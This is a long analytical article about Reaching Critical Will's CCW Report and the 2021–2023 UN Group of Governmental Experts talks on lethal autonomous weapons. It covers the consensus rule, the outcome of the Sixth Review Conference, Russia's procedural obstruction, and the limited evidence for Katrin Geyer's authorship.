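# Katrin Geyer and the CCW Report on the autonomous weapons talks, 2021–2023

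## The talks, the CCW Report and who wrote it

The *CCW Report* is a bulletin on United Nations disarmament talks in Geneva. Reaching Critical Will (RCW), the disarmament programme of the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom (WILPF), publishes it during meetings or soon after they end. From 2021 to 2023 its main subject was autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention. UN documents call them "lethal autonomous weapons systems", or LAWS. Katrin Geyer belonged to RCW for at least part of that time. The people who produced the bulletin attended the meetings as observers and also lobbied the governments they were observing, which affects how far a reader can rely on it.

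### The CCW and its group of experts

The 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is a short general treaty with separate protocols that restrict particular weapons, including landmines and booby-traps, incendiary weapons, and blinding lasers. More than 120 states have joined. These states, called high contracting parties, decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a text. About every five years they hold a Review Conference, where they can start new work.

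RCW's director, Ray Acheson (2021), recounts in *CCW Report, Vol. 9, No. 1* that the CCW took up autonomous weapons in 2014, after earlier debate in the UN Human Rights Council. The parties held informal expert meetings for three years and then handed the subject to a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which first met in 2017. Despite the group's name, any party may take part, and most national delegates are diplomats. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) and non-governmental organisations also attend and speak, but they have no say in the decisions and are not guaranteed a seat. Before the August 2021 session, Richard Moyes (2021) warned in *CCW Report, Vol. 9, No. 2* that limits on numbers in the room might exclude civil society.

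The parties agree on a mandate that determines what the GGE may do. In 2019 they gave it two years to "clarify, consider, and develop" aspects of a "normative and operational framework". This wording was vague enough that governments could agree to discuss a framework while disagreeing about whether it should be a treaty, a political declaration or a list of good practices. The GGE was to bring recommendations to the Sixth Review Conference in December 2021. Its chair that year, the Belgian ambassador Marc Pecsteen de Buytswerve, combined the delegations' proposals into a single paper for the group to work on, according to the 2022 yearbook of the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI.

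The Review Conference gave the group ten more days of meetings in 2022. According to Digital Watch's *Group of governmental experts on autonomous weapons to continue work in 2022*, the group was to consider proposals and work out, by consensus, possible measures and other options for the framework. Neither mandate required the GGE to negotiate a treaty.

The delegations disagreed widely about what the talks should produce. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* lists the kinds of proposal they discussed: legally binding instruments under the CCW, a non-binding instrument, a clarification of how existing law applies, and a mix of prohibitions and regulations based on international humanitarian law (the law of armed conflict). Some delegations held that no further legal measures were necessary. The disagreement continued after 2023. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN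 Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), a record number of states favoured negotiating binding rules by the time the GGE finished a further three-year round of work in September 2026.

Two Reaching Critical Will overview pages, *2021 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW)* and *2023 CCW Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems*, give most of the dates for the GGE's meetings and for the two wider CCW meetings of 2021. For 2022, the editions of the bulletin give the dates of the meetings they cover. For example, Acheson (2022), in *CCW Report, Vol. 10, No. 3*, gives the dates of the online discussions in April.

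**2021**

- 28 June–2 July: informal consultations, online
- 3–13 August: GGE session
- 6–8 September: Preparatory Committee for the Review Conference
- 24 September–1 October: GGE session
- 2–8 December: GGE session
- 13–17 December: Sixth Review Conference

**2022**

- 7–11 March: first GGE session
- 26–27 April: informal meeting, online
- 1 and 3 June: informal meeting, online
- 27 and 29 June: informal meeting, online
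- 25–29 July: second GGE session

**2023**

- 6–10 March: first GGE session
- 20 April and 2 May: informal meetings, online
- 15–19 May: second GGE session

RCW's overview page gives 5 July 2021 as the end of the first informal consultations, but Acheson's editorial of 13 July and Reaching Critical Will's *Informal consultations on autonomous weapons show the imperative of prohibition* (2021) give 2 July. The 2 July date is the better one, since Acheson was writing less than two weeks after the event and Moyes also places the discussions in the last week of June.

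### An advocate's bulletin

RCW has been open about using the bulletin for advocacy as well as reporting. Ahead of the Review Conference, its *November E-News* promised subscribers "analysis and advocacy, and highlights from the expert discussions". RCW represents WILPF in the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (now Stop Killer Robots), the international coalition that wants a treaty on autonomous weapons. In announcing the 2016 expert meeting, WILPF (2016) said RCW would be there to press for a preventative ban and to report on and analyse the proceedings. An account of an earlier CCW meeting on WILPF's website names WILPF as a co-founder of the campaign, along with the British group Article 36.

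A typical edition opens with a signed editorial, which RCW also publishes as a separate web page. The full edition is a PDF, in which the editorial is followed by reports of what delegations said, arranged by topic. In the first edition of 2021, Acheson's editorial briefly summarises the proposals for prohibitions and regulations and refers the reader to the report on the consultations for details.

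The editorials are openly partisan, but their positions sometimes differ. Moyes, a guest writer from the campaign, makes three demands in the second edition's editorial. States should prohibit autonomous weapons that cannot be used with meaningful human control, prohibit those that would target people, and accept positive obligations to keep meaningful human control over the rest. Moyes was encouraged that many governments, including some that wanted best practices rather than a treaty, had begun to organize their own positions into the same two tiers of prohibition and regulation.

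Acheson had gone further three weeks before, calling a ban on autonomous weapons against people essential but insufficient and arguing that the better course is "to prohibit autonomous weapon systems outright". This is partly because Acheson doubts that governments can keep to any particular limit once they start handing tasks over to machines. Acheson also expects states of the global north to use these weapons mostly against the global south. The argument rests on a wider pacifism as well. Acheson responds to the claim that more precise weapons would spare civilians by saying that weapons cannot save lives and that only policies which prevent their use can. A government lawyer who thinks a better sensor might tell a bus from a troop carrier will not find that point answered, because Acheson rejects the terms of the argument.

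"The CCW Report's view" is an imprecise phrase because the campaign's programme would leave some autonomous weapons legal under strict control, while the director of RCW would rather have none.

### What an editorial can prove, and what it can't

An editorial is excellent evidence of what its author thought when writing it. It is also decent evidence of facts the author could observe and others could check, such as which states tabled a paper. It is much weaker evidence of motives or of how many states stood on each side.

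In the summer of 2021, Acheson's editorials placed France first in the resisting minority and then in the majority that wanted further action. The July editorial groups France with Australia, India, Israel, Russia, Turkey, the United States and a few others as governments that support developing autonomous weapons with as few limits as possible. It also reports that France had proposed prohibiting "fully" autonomous systems and permitting "partially" autonomous ones, some of them under regulation. Acheson objects that France defined the first class so narrowly (weapons operating with no human interaction at all, or weapons built by other machines) that nearly everything would fall into the second. That is a fair objection, and readers can weigh it for themselves. But in August, Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 9, No. 3*, another Acheson editorial, lists France and Germany among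 the states that had put forward elements for a framework, then immediately says that most states clearly want further action.

Both editorials may well describe the French paper correctly, but neither counts the states on each side. The proposals in the August passage come from seventeen states, in a treaty with more than 120 parties, so "most" must also be based on statements from the floor and some guess about the delegations that did not speak.

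The bulletin's meeting reports are evidence of who said what, in detail that the GGE's own reports rarely reach. In *CCW Report, Vol. 10, No. 5*, Laura Varella and Pytlak (2022) go through the online discussions of late June 2022 theme by theme, and their section on risk assessment starts with the paragraph of a joint text to which France drew attention. Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic's *Crunch Time on Killer Robots* takes states' positions from the UN's audio recordings and, in some cases, from the *CCW Report* of 4 October 2021. The clinic also favours new law, so its use of the bulletin is not neutral confirmation of accuracy, but it shows that people with access to the recordings thought the reports good enough to cite. RCW still chose what to include, and the recordings are the better source where exact wording matters.

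The August 2021 session ended with a day of mostly informal talks that were not webcast, so there is no recording of them. Acheson (2021) writes in *CCW Report, Vol. 9, No. 4* that these talks "seemed to mostly consist of bickering over process". The word "seemed" matters because the bulletin may have no better information than anyone else about what happens off the webcast. In such cases, its account needs support from a delegation that was present.

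The title of a lead article doesn't reliably show whether it is an argument or a meeting report. Most of the 2021 lead articles have the word "Editorial" in their titles. Reaching Critical Will (2022) lists ten 2022 editions on its site, and only the first has a lead article labelled that way. The lead articles in the later editions include both arguments like Acheson's and straightforward meeting reports like the one by Varella and Pytlak.

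Official records have the opposite strengths. When the GGE adopts a report, as it did at the end of its 2023 session under the number CCW/GGE.1/2023/2, the text shows what every party present was willing to let pass. It shows little about who resisted a stronger version, or why, because drafting an agreed text removes the traces of disagreement. A chair's summary is weaker evidence of agreement, since the chair issues it on their own responsibility and it commits nobody, but this also leaves the chair freer to describe the arguments. The 2020–2021 round ended with such a summary, as Digital Watch's *Chair summary highlights GGE on LAWS' work* (2021) explains. To establish that one state blocked something, a historian would want the recording or the state's own statement first, then the meeting report, and then the editorial for the campaigners' interpretation.

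### Geyer and the bylines

Only one dated document links Geyer to RCW. WILPF's *Register today* (2021), a notice for an online discussion on 6 October 2021, names the moderator as "Katrin Geyer of Reaching Critical Will". That was five days after the GGE's autumn session closed, so Geyer was with RCW while the talks were going on. The discussion, however, was about militarism and climate change, ahead of the Glasgow climate conference. The notice gives no job title, and Geyer's starting date at RCW is not on record.

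The date Geyer left the disarmament programme is only a little clearer. An article of 15 September 2025, written with Mitzi Jonelle Tan of the campaign for a fossil fuel treaty, gives Geyer's affiliation as "WILPF", without mentioning the programme. In January 2026, Reaching Critical Will's *Staff* page listed only Acheson, Emma Bjertén and Varella. Geyer therefore left the programme, though evidently not WILPF, between October 2021 and January 2026, and probably before the 2025 article.

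The bylines on the bulletin's lead articles are better documented. Twelve editions from 2021, ten from 2022 and three from 2023 are known, and authorship is certain for 22 of the 25 lead articles. Acheson wrote eighteen alone and one with Allison Pytlak, a WILPF colleague. Their joint article (Acheson and Pytlak, 2022, in *CCW Report, Vol. 10, No. 4*) covers the online meeting of early June 2022, on human control, ethics and accountability.

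| Author of the lead article | 2021 (vol. 9) | 2022 (vol. 10) | 2023 (vol. 11) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acheson | nos. 1, 3–6, 8, 10–12 | nos. 1–3, 6–8, 10 | nos. 2, 3 |
| Acheson and Pytlak | – | no. 4 | – |
| Varella and Pytlak | – | no. 5 | – |
| Varella | – | – | no. 1 |
| Moyes | no. 2 | – | – |
| Not established | nos. 7, 9 | no. 9 | – |

No signed contribution by Geyer to the *CCW Report* is known from 2021, 2022 or 2023. Three lead articles and the meeting reports in the PDF editions have no confirmed author. A staff member's work would most likely appear in the meeting reports, and Geyer may have written some of them, but crediting Geyer with any particular one would be a guess.

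The writing under Geyer's name is later and concerns the environment. Tan and Geyer (2025) argue in *9 Ways Fossil Fuels Are Tied to Conflict*, from a feminist peace perspective, that a Fossil Fuel Non-Proliferation Treaty could break a cycle in which fossil fuels feed conflict, militarism and inequality. Their companion article, *8 reasons why the world cannot afford to keep choosing bombs*, accompanied the launch of a paper on funding a just transition by reducing military spending. Both continue the theme of the 2021 discussion, and neither is about the GGE. Nearly all the arguments in the bulletin's editorials against the consensus rule, particular governments and thin outcomes are Acheson's.

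## Consensus as a veto: 2021 and the Sixth Review Conference

Under the CCW's consensus rule, the parties adopt a text if no state objects. A government that dislikes a text can let it through by staying silent, as many did in December 2021, whereas unanimity would require every state to vote in favour. But one objection is enough to block a text, so a state determined to stop it has as much power under consensus as it would under unanimity. Majority voting would let the text pass despite a minority's objections.

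Acheson (2021), in *Convergence against killer robots*, blamed the CCW's lack of progress on treating consensus as unanimity. Acheson preferred to use consensus to bring positions together until they produced an outcome that suited the majority. This leaves open what the chair should do if one delegation still objects at the end of the discussion. Dropping the text would give that delegation a veto, while adopting it would amount to majority rule. A month later Acheson (2021), in *CCW struggles*, used the more exact phrase "consensus-as-veto" and suggested that the parties could change the rules of procedure, which would presumably also need consensus, or find creative ways around them.

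### What the states converged on

Acheson reported in *The imperative of preventing autonomous violence* (2021) that the GGE held no formal session in 2021 until August because Russia had refused meetings that were not fully in person. After the first week of that session, Acheson wrote that most governments were coalescing around prohibitions and regulations. The editorial lists 23 states that had called for a legally binding instrument that week, along with the ICRC, the campaign and the Non-Aligned Movement, a large bloc of mostly developing countries. Moyes (2021), in *CCW Group of Governmental Experts August 2021 meeting analysis*, was just as encouraged. Delegations had talked past each other in earlier years, and Moyes called their new agreement on the basic shape of a policy "a major political achievement".

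*Intergovernmental efforts to address the challenges posed by autonomous weapon systems* (Bruun 2022), the SIPRI yearbook chapter on the 2021 talks, suggests that the convergence was real but limited. Delegations were moving towards regulating autonomous weapons by how armed forces use them rather than by how autonomous they are, and towards prohibiting weapons that cannot be used in compliance with international humanitarian law. Using such weapons is already illegal, so a government could accept that prohibition without giving anything up. Stricter proposals divided the group. The ICRC, for example, wanted to rule out autonomous weapons that target people, but France, the Netherlands and Switzerland argued that this was not legally feasible. A majority wanted "human control" as the standard, but Canada, Israel, the United States and others opposed the term, and the group did not adopt it.

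The number of states that wanted a treaty is also less clear than the editorials suggest. Acheson's list of 23 includes Switzerland, which Bruun describes in December as not supporting a legally binding instrument. By the end of the year, Stop Killer Robots counted 68 states in favour (*Historic opportunity to regulate killer robots fails*). Klare's *Conference Makes No Progress on Robotic Weapons* (*Arms Control Today*, 2022) puts the number of CCW parties at 125. If all 68 were parties, they made up a little over half. Acheson's "vast majority" is therefore wrong for the parties counted individually, though it may well be right for the delegations that took the floor, or if one counts every member of the blocs that spoke for a treaty.

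One paragraph of the chair's August paper acknowledged that data sets can carry racial and gender bias into algorithms, with implications for compliance with the law. According to Acheson's *Disrupting denialism* (2021), thirteen states supported the paragraph and India, Russia and the United States opposed it. Seven others, including France, Japan and the United Kingdom, wanted more study and softer wording. Bruun confirms that Russia and the United States thought the subject premature. On those numbers, the paragraph would have won a vote even if all seven had sided with the opponents, but under consensus any one of the three opponents could keep it out of an agreed text.

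In the autumn session the delegations argued mainly about whether existing law was enough. At least 20 individual states, besides the Non-Aligned Movement, wanted new law, according to a paper the Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic wrote with Human Rights Watch. India, Russia and the United States were the most prominent opponents. Portugal suggested a non-binding compendium of the existing rules as a compromise, and said it would not prejudice a later treaty. Several opponents of a treaty then backed the compendium as the way forward, while the Philippines called it a "distraction".

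### From "negotiate an instrument" to "consider proposals"

For the Review Conference, Pecsteen, the GGE's chair, proposed a political declaration to record progress so far and a new mandate to work on an instrument. Acheson (2021), in *Good faith and ambition need apply*, called the recommendation to start negotiations "critical". Stop Killer Robots' *GGE pushes decisions to critical Review Conference* (2021) quotes its key words as "negotiate an instrument". This did not guarantee a treaty, since an instrument can be a political document, and campaigners were still pressing for a mandate that included the words "legally binding".

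The dates of the GGE's drafts come from Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2021 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*. Main Committee II, which dealt with autonomous weapons at the Review Conference, issued drafts on 14, 16 and 17 December, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the Sixth CCW Review Conference*.

| Date | Text | Future work on autonomous weapons | Loss at this step |
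|---|---|---|---|
| 22 November | GGE draft report | A political declaration, and a new GGE to "negotiate an instrument" | – |
| 6 and 7 December | Two revised drafts | An instrument, probably still included on 7 December | None known to the main proposal |
| 8 December | Final GGE draft | No recommendation on a mandate | Both the declaration and the negotiations |
| 16 December | Revised committee draft | A GGE to "consider proposals" and elaborate "possible measures" | Any instruction to negotiate, which the committee did not restore |
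| 17 December | Adopted mandate | The same task, with ten days of meetings in 2022 | The 15 or 20 days that most delegations preferred |

The entry for 7 December is based on a footnote in Bruun, who quotes the proposal for an "instrument on the regulation of weapons systems" and dates the draft to November. But the link in the footnote leads to the second revision, which Reaching Critical Will dates 7 December. If the link is right, the proposal was still in the text the day before the session closed. That fits the campaign's account, in which the substance disappeared on the last day, and a statement of 8 December, cited by Bruun, in which the United States objected that the word "instrument" suggested a preference for a treaty.

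The delegations had been far apart all week. On 2 December, India, Turkey and the United States said the draft declaration went too far and the group should stay with what it had already agreed, such as the eleven guiding principles of 2019. Austria, Brazil, Chile, Ireland and Mexico thought a declaration that merely repeated those principles would be worth little. Russia opposed Pecsteen's new mandate entirely and, like India, wanted to renew the old one. Pecsteen appealed for "constructive ambiguity", meaning wording that each side could read in its own way. By the evening of 8 December the group had agreed on only a few paragraphs, including one recording that it had considered how to reflect its deliberations "but no consensus was reached".

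The GGE did agree on a report, but it was nearly empty. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists it as CCW/GGE.1/2021/3. Annex III contains a chair's summary of the discussion of the law, human control and accountability that should have become the declaration, according to Boulanin's chapter in SIPRI's next yearbook, *Intergovernmental efforts to address the challenges posed by autonomous weapon systems*, which has the same title as Bruun's. Klare writes that Russia and other opponents blocked the group from submitting a report at all. Taken literally, that is wrong, since the Review Conference received the report on its first day. Acheson (2021) writes more accurately, in *Advancing work against weapons at the CCW Review Conference*, that the group failed to adopt recommendations. The annexed summary was not agreed text, and at the Review Conference Russia objected even to references to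 it.

Because the GGE had recommended no mandate, the Review Conference had to find one in a week. Delegations worked out the wording in closed informal consultations. Acheson (2021) recounts in *Multilateralism vs. consensus in the quest for a mandate* that when the committee discussed the result in public on 16 December, nearly every delegation that spoke regretted its lack of ambition. They said they would join a consensus only in a spirit of compromise. The conference adopted the mandate the next day.

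The mandate allowed the GGE to discuss any proposal a state brought, from a treaty to a code of conduct, and to work out measures in detail as long as no party objected. The group could take into account "the example of existing protocols". Supporters of a treaty could use this phrase because the CCW's protocols are binding, and eleven states tabled a draft protocol in 2022. Governments that wanted something voluntary could equally use the words "other options". The GGE was also to build on its earlier conclusions and bring in legal, military and technological expertise. It was not instructed to negotiate, and it had ten days to meet, half as many as in 2021. Boulanin considers the mandate a rollover of the previous one with minor adjustments, which means Russia got something close to what it had asked for.

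### Who blocked agreement

The published accounts name different states. Boulanin attributes much of the GGE's failure to Russia and a handful of others, "India and Cuba in particular", because they opposed most of the draft. Bruun reports that many delegations saw Russia as a significant obstacle. Stop Killer Robots names the United States, the United Kingdom, India and Russia. UNA-UK, a British UN association that hosts the campaign's UK chapter, names the same four in nearly the same words in *Crucial UN meeting on killer robots as Reith Lectures highlight growing concern*, so the two pages are effectively one account. Klare blames "Russia and other opponents" for the fate of the report, and Russia and the United States for the general lack of progress. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots Military Powers Stymie Ban* (2021) refers to "major military powers".

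Much of the disagreement arises because the states were blocking different things. The United States took part in the drafting but objected to the word "instrument" and promoted a voluntary code of conduct. Russia objected to the whole approach and, like India, wanted to keep the old mandate. Either the American or the Russian objection was enough to keep negotiations out of the text. Russia's resistance may also have prevented a more modest outcome, perhaps a short declaration, though India, Turkey and the United States had their own complaints about the draft. There is less evidence that the United Kingdom blocked the text. Bruun lists it among the states that warned against premature regulation, but only the campaign's account includes it among those that blocked the text on 8 December.

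Cuba's role is awkward for the campaigners. Bruun counts it among the states that wanted a legally binding instrument, and Acheson quotes it approvingly on the danger of failing to act. If Boulanin is right, Cuba helped to defeat the draft that might have led to such an instrument. Boulanin does not explain why. Boulanin's sources for the group's failure are Bruun and an Acheson editorial of 17 December, from a thirteenth edition of the 2021 bulletin, so SIPRI's account is not fully independent of Reaching Critical Will's.

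The governments complained more cautiously. In a joint statement, sixteen states asked those who use a veto to do so "responsibly and seldom", after exhausting every other avenue, but did not ask to change the consensus rule. Bruun dates the statement to 8 December, but Reaching Critical Will's *Statements from the Sixth CCW Review Conference* and Boulanin date it to 17 December, when Switzerland delivered it. Boulanin reads it as condemning Russia without naming it. The signatories included Switzerland and Finland, which had supported the compendium in the autumn, so annoyance with the veto went well beyond the states that wanted a treaty.

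### The case for negotiating elsewhere

In an editorial of 16 December, Acheson notes that any party to the CCW can block a decision, and argues that the states developing autonomous weapons will use that power because they profit politically and economically from war. Acheson concludes that the CCW can produce only what those states will tolerate, and that the majority should look to treaties negotiated outside consensus-based forums.

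The events of 2021 fit the prediction about the developing states well, apart from Cuba. But the prediction is too strong as a general law, because military powers do sometimes accept limits in the CCW, though they choose which ones. The parties agreed to ban blinding laser weapons in 1995 under the same rule. According to a UN transcript, the GGE adopted a set of elements for an instrument by consensus in September 2026, without settling the instrument's legal nature. Human Rights Watch called the group's final report "significantly watered down", as Acheson would have expected.

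Acheson is more convincing on how the consensus rule affects bargaining. *Bracketing human suffering and gender diversity* (Acheson, 2021) describes a paragraph on women's participation that Panama proposed for the Review Conference's declaration. Russia asked for weaker wording and Panama accepted it. A few hours later Russia wanted the entire paragraph deleted, including the language it had suggested, and Ireland had to ask the chair whether it had understood correctly. A concession ordinarily secures something in return, but Russia could still veto the paragraph after Panama had made one.

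Acheson reports that the United States answered the critics on 16 December. Its delegation argued that disappointment is not the same as failure, that a lack of consensus does not mean multilateralism is eroding, and that states should recognise their differences and keep working until they can agree. According to a UN transcript, Turkey defended the CCW on similar grounds in 2026, calling discussion there "on the basis of consensus" the most productive way to pursue the subject. This argument has some merit, because an agreement that includes the main military powers would be worth more than one that leaves them out, and getting one takes patience.

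But the American argument sets no limit on how long to wait, and delay suits some states better than others. Palestine pointed out in the same debate that postponement gives weapons developers time to work before any rules exist. New Zealand's disarmament minister, Phil Twyford, had made the related point in September that governments will be even harder to move once their powerful economic and military interests depend on these weapons, and Acheson (2021) takes this up in *Constraining militarism and controlling weapons*. The US delegation was also asking others to wait for a consensus that it was helping to withhold. Acheson replied that the United States, Russia and a few others block agreement or wear the rest down, and called this bullying. The word seems fair for Russia's conduct that week, but less so for an American objection to one term in a draft.

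A harder objection is that a treaty binds only the states that join it. If the United States and Russia stayed out, the rules would apply mainly to countries that were never going to build the most advanced autonomous weapons. Acheson had argued in August that a prohibition would have an effect even if the developers rejected it, through stigma, industry guidelines and economic incentives. The models are the Mine Ban Treaty and the Convention on Cluster Munitions, which concerned states negotiated on their own after the CCW failed to deal with the harm from those weapons in the 1990s and 2000s.

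The precedents prove that a majority can make a treaty without the great powers, but they are weaker evidence that such a treaty would restrain those powers. The United States, Russia, China and India have joined neither agreement, and the editorials assert that stigma has an effect without measuring it. Autonomous weapons are also harder to control by treaty than landmines. Inspectors can count mines and armies can destroy them, whereas autonomy may be a software setting in a weapon that a crew can also operate by hand, so outsiders would struggle to tell who was complying. Campaigners against mines could point to the people mines had maimed. Acheson wants to act before autonomous weapons have such victims, which is a good reason for a ban but makes it harder to create the stigma the argument depends on.

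States could take the issue out of the CCW either by setting up their own process, as they did for mines and cluster munitions, or by going to the UN General Assembly, where, as Klare notes, majority rule applies. The Assembly route had already led to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which no nuclear-armed state has joined. The Assembly clearly had the votes for some kind of action. In October 2026, 163 states supported a resolution on autonomous weapons in one of its committees, according to Stop Killer Robots, but a resolution is much easier to support than a treaty.

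By the end of the Review Conference, the campaign had decided that an outside process looked like "the only pathway forward". Its members had differed over how much depended on the conference. UNA-UK had called it a "make-or-break week", while Article 36's *CCW Review Conference will provide a foundation for negotiations regardless of outcome* told states that a clear collective voice for a treaty mattered more than the result of the meeting. Among governments, Brazil, Chile and Mexico explicitly raised the possibility of leaving, in a joint statement on the last day. Klare reports that most states said they would come back for the ten days in 2022.

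## Obstruction through procedure

The *CCW Report* tends to treat three kinds of government conduct as one: arguing that a proposal is a bad idea, withholding consensus from a text, and objecting to the agenda, the meeting format or the people in the room, so that delegations argue about procedure or talk where nobody can record them.

Russia did all of these in 2022. Acheson (2022) reports in *Potential convergence confronts persistent obstinance at the GGE on autonomous weapons* that on 25 July the Russian delegation argued that autonomous weapons are not unusual enough to need "restrictive regimes". This was an argument on the merits, and Cuba and Pakistan answered it from the floor. Refusing to adopt the agenda, by contrast, delays the debate in which other states could reply.

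A procedural objection can still be sincere. One test is whether the remedy a government demands would solve the problem it complains about.

### Meeting formats in the pandemic

The GGE had planned ten days of meetings for 2020. When the pandemic disrupted them, most states, including France and the United States, wanted to continue online or in hybrid form. Russia wanted to postpone the meetings until delegates could attend in person. Pakistan, South Africa and Venezuela also criticised remote meetings, according to Bruun's *The group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems*, SIPRI's account of that year. The critics pointed to time differences and gaps in technical capacity, which are real problems for a delegation with a poor connection.

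The group agreed to meet in hybrid format for five days in September and five in November. Russia stayed away in September, although many delegates attended in Geneva. Fifty-six states had joined the meeting, but Russia insisted in a paper of 13 April 2021 that it had "no official status". According to Human Rights Watch, the dispute over this claim contributed to the last-minute postponement of the CCW's annual meeting and of the November talks on autonomous weapons. The parties did not agree on dates and office holders for 2021 until April.

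The pandemic was also to blame. Reaching Critical Will's *2020 CCW Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems* gives COVID-19 as the reason for postponing the November session and does not mention Russia. In July 2021 Acheson wrote that Russia's objections had kept the consultations of 28 June to 2 July informal, but blamed the wider lack of progress on both the pandemic and "government intransigence". Bruun concludes that some states, Russia in particular, may have deliberately exploited the argument over formalities to halt the process.

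Governments mainly lost time to prepare. The parties had planned 20 days of meetings across 2020 and 2021, and the group eventually got the full number, since the formal sessions of 2021 add up to 20 weekdays. But those sessions all fell between August and December, just before the Review Conference, so governments had little time to reconsider their positions between them.

Russia's papers suggest that it cared a good deal about what counted as official. The April paper concerned the status of the 2020 meetings. Working paper WP.10, which UNODA lists among the 2021 session documents, is a Russian position on the status of the chair's summary. Its title mentions neither meeting formats nor travel, and it predates Russia's March 2022 complaint about sanctions. Status matters in the CCW because the GGE is mandated to build on its earlier conclusions. A government that wants no new rules therefore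 has a reason to dispute whether a meeting or a summary counts.

### The March 2022 session

The Review Conference had decided that the 2022 sessions would take place in person, the format Russia wanted. The GGE opened on 7 March, less than two weeks after Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The Russian delegation refused to let the group meet in formal mode, saying it was being "discriminated against" because sanctions made it harder for its experts to travel from Moscow to Geneva.

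The group works by consensus, so it could not adopt even an agenda over this objection. Acheson's *We will not weaponise our way out of horror* (2022) reports that the argument took up Monday and Tuesday. Russia then allowed substantive discussion only in informal meetings, and the webcast stopped. The United Nations' *Report of the 2022 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2022) supports this timetable but does not explain it. It records that the session opened on 7 March, that the group met informally from 9 to 11 March, and that it adopted its agenda on 25 July.

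Most delegations rejected the complaint. Germany accepted that travel had become less convenient but said it was still possible, and that Russia had chosen not to send anyone from Moscow. Switzerland said it had no restrictions that would keep Russian officials out. The United Kingdom said COVID travel rules had kept it and a few other states away from the Review Conference three months earlier, and that those states had not held up the meeting. New Zealand said the group's inability to manage the situation "must look increasingly bizarre" to outsiders.

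The only Russian working paper on the UN's list for the 2022 sessions concerns the application of international law to autonomous weapons, and it does not appear to set out the complaint. The complaint does explain part of Russia's conduct, since a delegation without its experts might well want to avoid formal decisions. But meeting informally did not get the experts to Geneva, and without a webcast they could not follow the discussion from Moscow. If distance was the problem, Russia should have welcomed the webcast, but it refused when Stop Killer Robots asked to keep it running and the chair, the Brazilian ambassador Flávio Soares Damico, agreed.

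Russia's conduct in July suggests a different motive. As the GGE drafted its annual report, Russia wanted the text to state that nobody had objected to meeting informally in March. Acheson (2022), in *Denial cannot stop the reality of momentum*, recalls that almost every other participant had objected, over two days. Russia also wanted the report to list only 25 and 26 July as the year's substantive discussion, arguing that informal talks did not belong in it. When the United States proposed explaining why the March talks had been informal, Russia objected.

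The adopted report contains neither the claim that nobody objected nor the American explanation. But it dates the discussion of the main agenda item to 25 and 26 July, as Russia had asked. Delegations had spent three days in March discussing three written proposals, including a roadmap towards a new protocol. The report includes the proposals in an annex but describes the March discussion only in a sentence about its format.

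Acheson wrote in the editorial that Russia had "hijacked" the session, and that the people who suffered actual discrimination were campaigners and delegates who could not travel to Geneva. That is a fair description of the week. Acheson then extended the charge to other states, writing that Russia, the United States, Israel and others "benefit from a stalemate". They may well benefit, but Acheson named no state that supported Russia's refusal.

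### Ten days or twenty

In July 2022 the delegations also disagreed about how long the GGE should meet in 2023. Acheson wrote on 28 July that most participants wanted 20 days and that Russia objected. The next day, Acheson's *Road to nowhere* (2022) described the supporters of 20 days as "many others". An unsigned news item from Reaching Critical Will, *No meaningful progress at the UN Group of Governmental Experts* (2022), uses the same phrase. None of the three sources names these states, so it is hard to tell whether they were a majority.

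The GGE did not recommend a number of meeting days and left the decision to the CCW's annual meeting in November. That meeting chose ten days, in two sessions of five, according to a draft GGE report (United Nations, 2023). The consensus rule favours whoever wants fewer days, because the group presumably cannot meet without an agreed number.

This is the weakest of the four cases for calling Russia's conduct obstruction. The 2022 sessions totalled ten days, as did those planned for 2020. A government that thinks existing law is sufficient has an honest reason to oppose paying for more talks. The Russian Federation (2024) later wrote that the GGE should keep a "discussion mandate" and that any spending from the CCW budget needs the parties' approval. Both points are consistent with holding ten days of talks in 2023, though neither is an argument for that length. Russia also withheld its consent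 openly, so the other delegations could argue back.

The limit did make other delays more serious. The two days that delegations lost in March 2022 were a fifth of the year's total, as Stop Killer Robots pointed out at the time.

Russia was not always the only state limiting the number of meeting days. *Autonomous weapons in a time of war* (Acheson, 2022) says that "a handful" of states developing the technology would accept only ten days for 2022. *Time to Leave the CCW Chatbox* (Acheson, 2023) instead names Russia, predicting that it "won't allow more" than ten days in the next mandate. In November 2023, the parties agreed on ten days a year.

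### Observers and civil society

Russia first tried to remove campaigners from the GGE's final negotiations in July 2022. Acheson reported on 28 July that India had backed an attempt to limit their participation. The following evening the meeting ran past the interpreters' hours and moved to another room, where Russia again demanded that civil society leave. Russia treated the meeting as informal, while Acheson insisted that such late sessions had always been public and that campaigners had attended them in 2018 and 2019. Damico let the campaigners stay. Acheson lists eleven states that had defended them, including Pakistan, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States, and Stop Killer Robots' *Russia leads an assault on progress at UN discussions* (2022), by Ousman Noor, adds Chile and Mexico.

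Noor also writes that Russia refused any further change to the draft that evening, even to correct grammar. That seems slightly overstated, since the group adopted the draft "as orally amended", according to the UN's report.

Damico, still in the chair in May 2023, ruled the other way. On the last scheduled day, Friday 19 May, delegations negotiated the report informally, with no stream or recording. They returned to formal mode ten minutes before closing time, then resumed informal talks. Campaigners and the ICRC came into the room, and Russia asked for their removal. Many states opposed this, according to Stop Killer Robots' *Convention on Conventional Weapons runs out of road as states adopt* (2023), but the chair told civil society to leave. The remaining delegations worked until 1 a.m. and adopted the report. Moyes (2023), in *UN expert talks on autonomous weapons continue to go round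 in circles*, adds that observer states and international organisations also had to leave. Both accounts come from within the campaign, which also complained that Russia had repeatedly interrupted the European Union and that observers could not comment on the draft.

The chair, Damico, granted Russia's demand, and the consensus rule alone does not explain that ruling. Neither account gives Damico's reasons. One possible reason is that the meeting, unlike in 2022, was plainly in informal mode, which strengthened Russia's procedural case, although Stop Killer Robots cites many earlier informal talks at which civil society had stayed. Another is that Damico needed Russia's consent to the report that night and had little time to argue.

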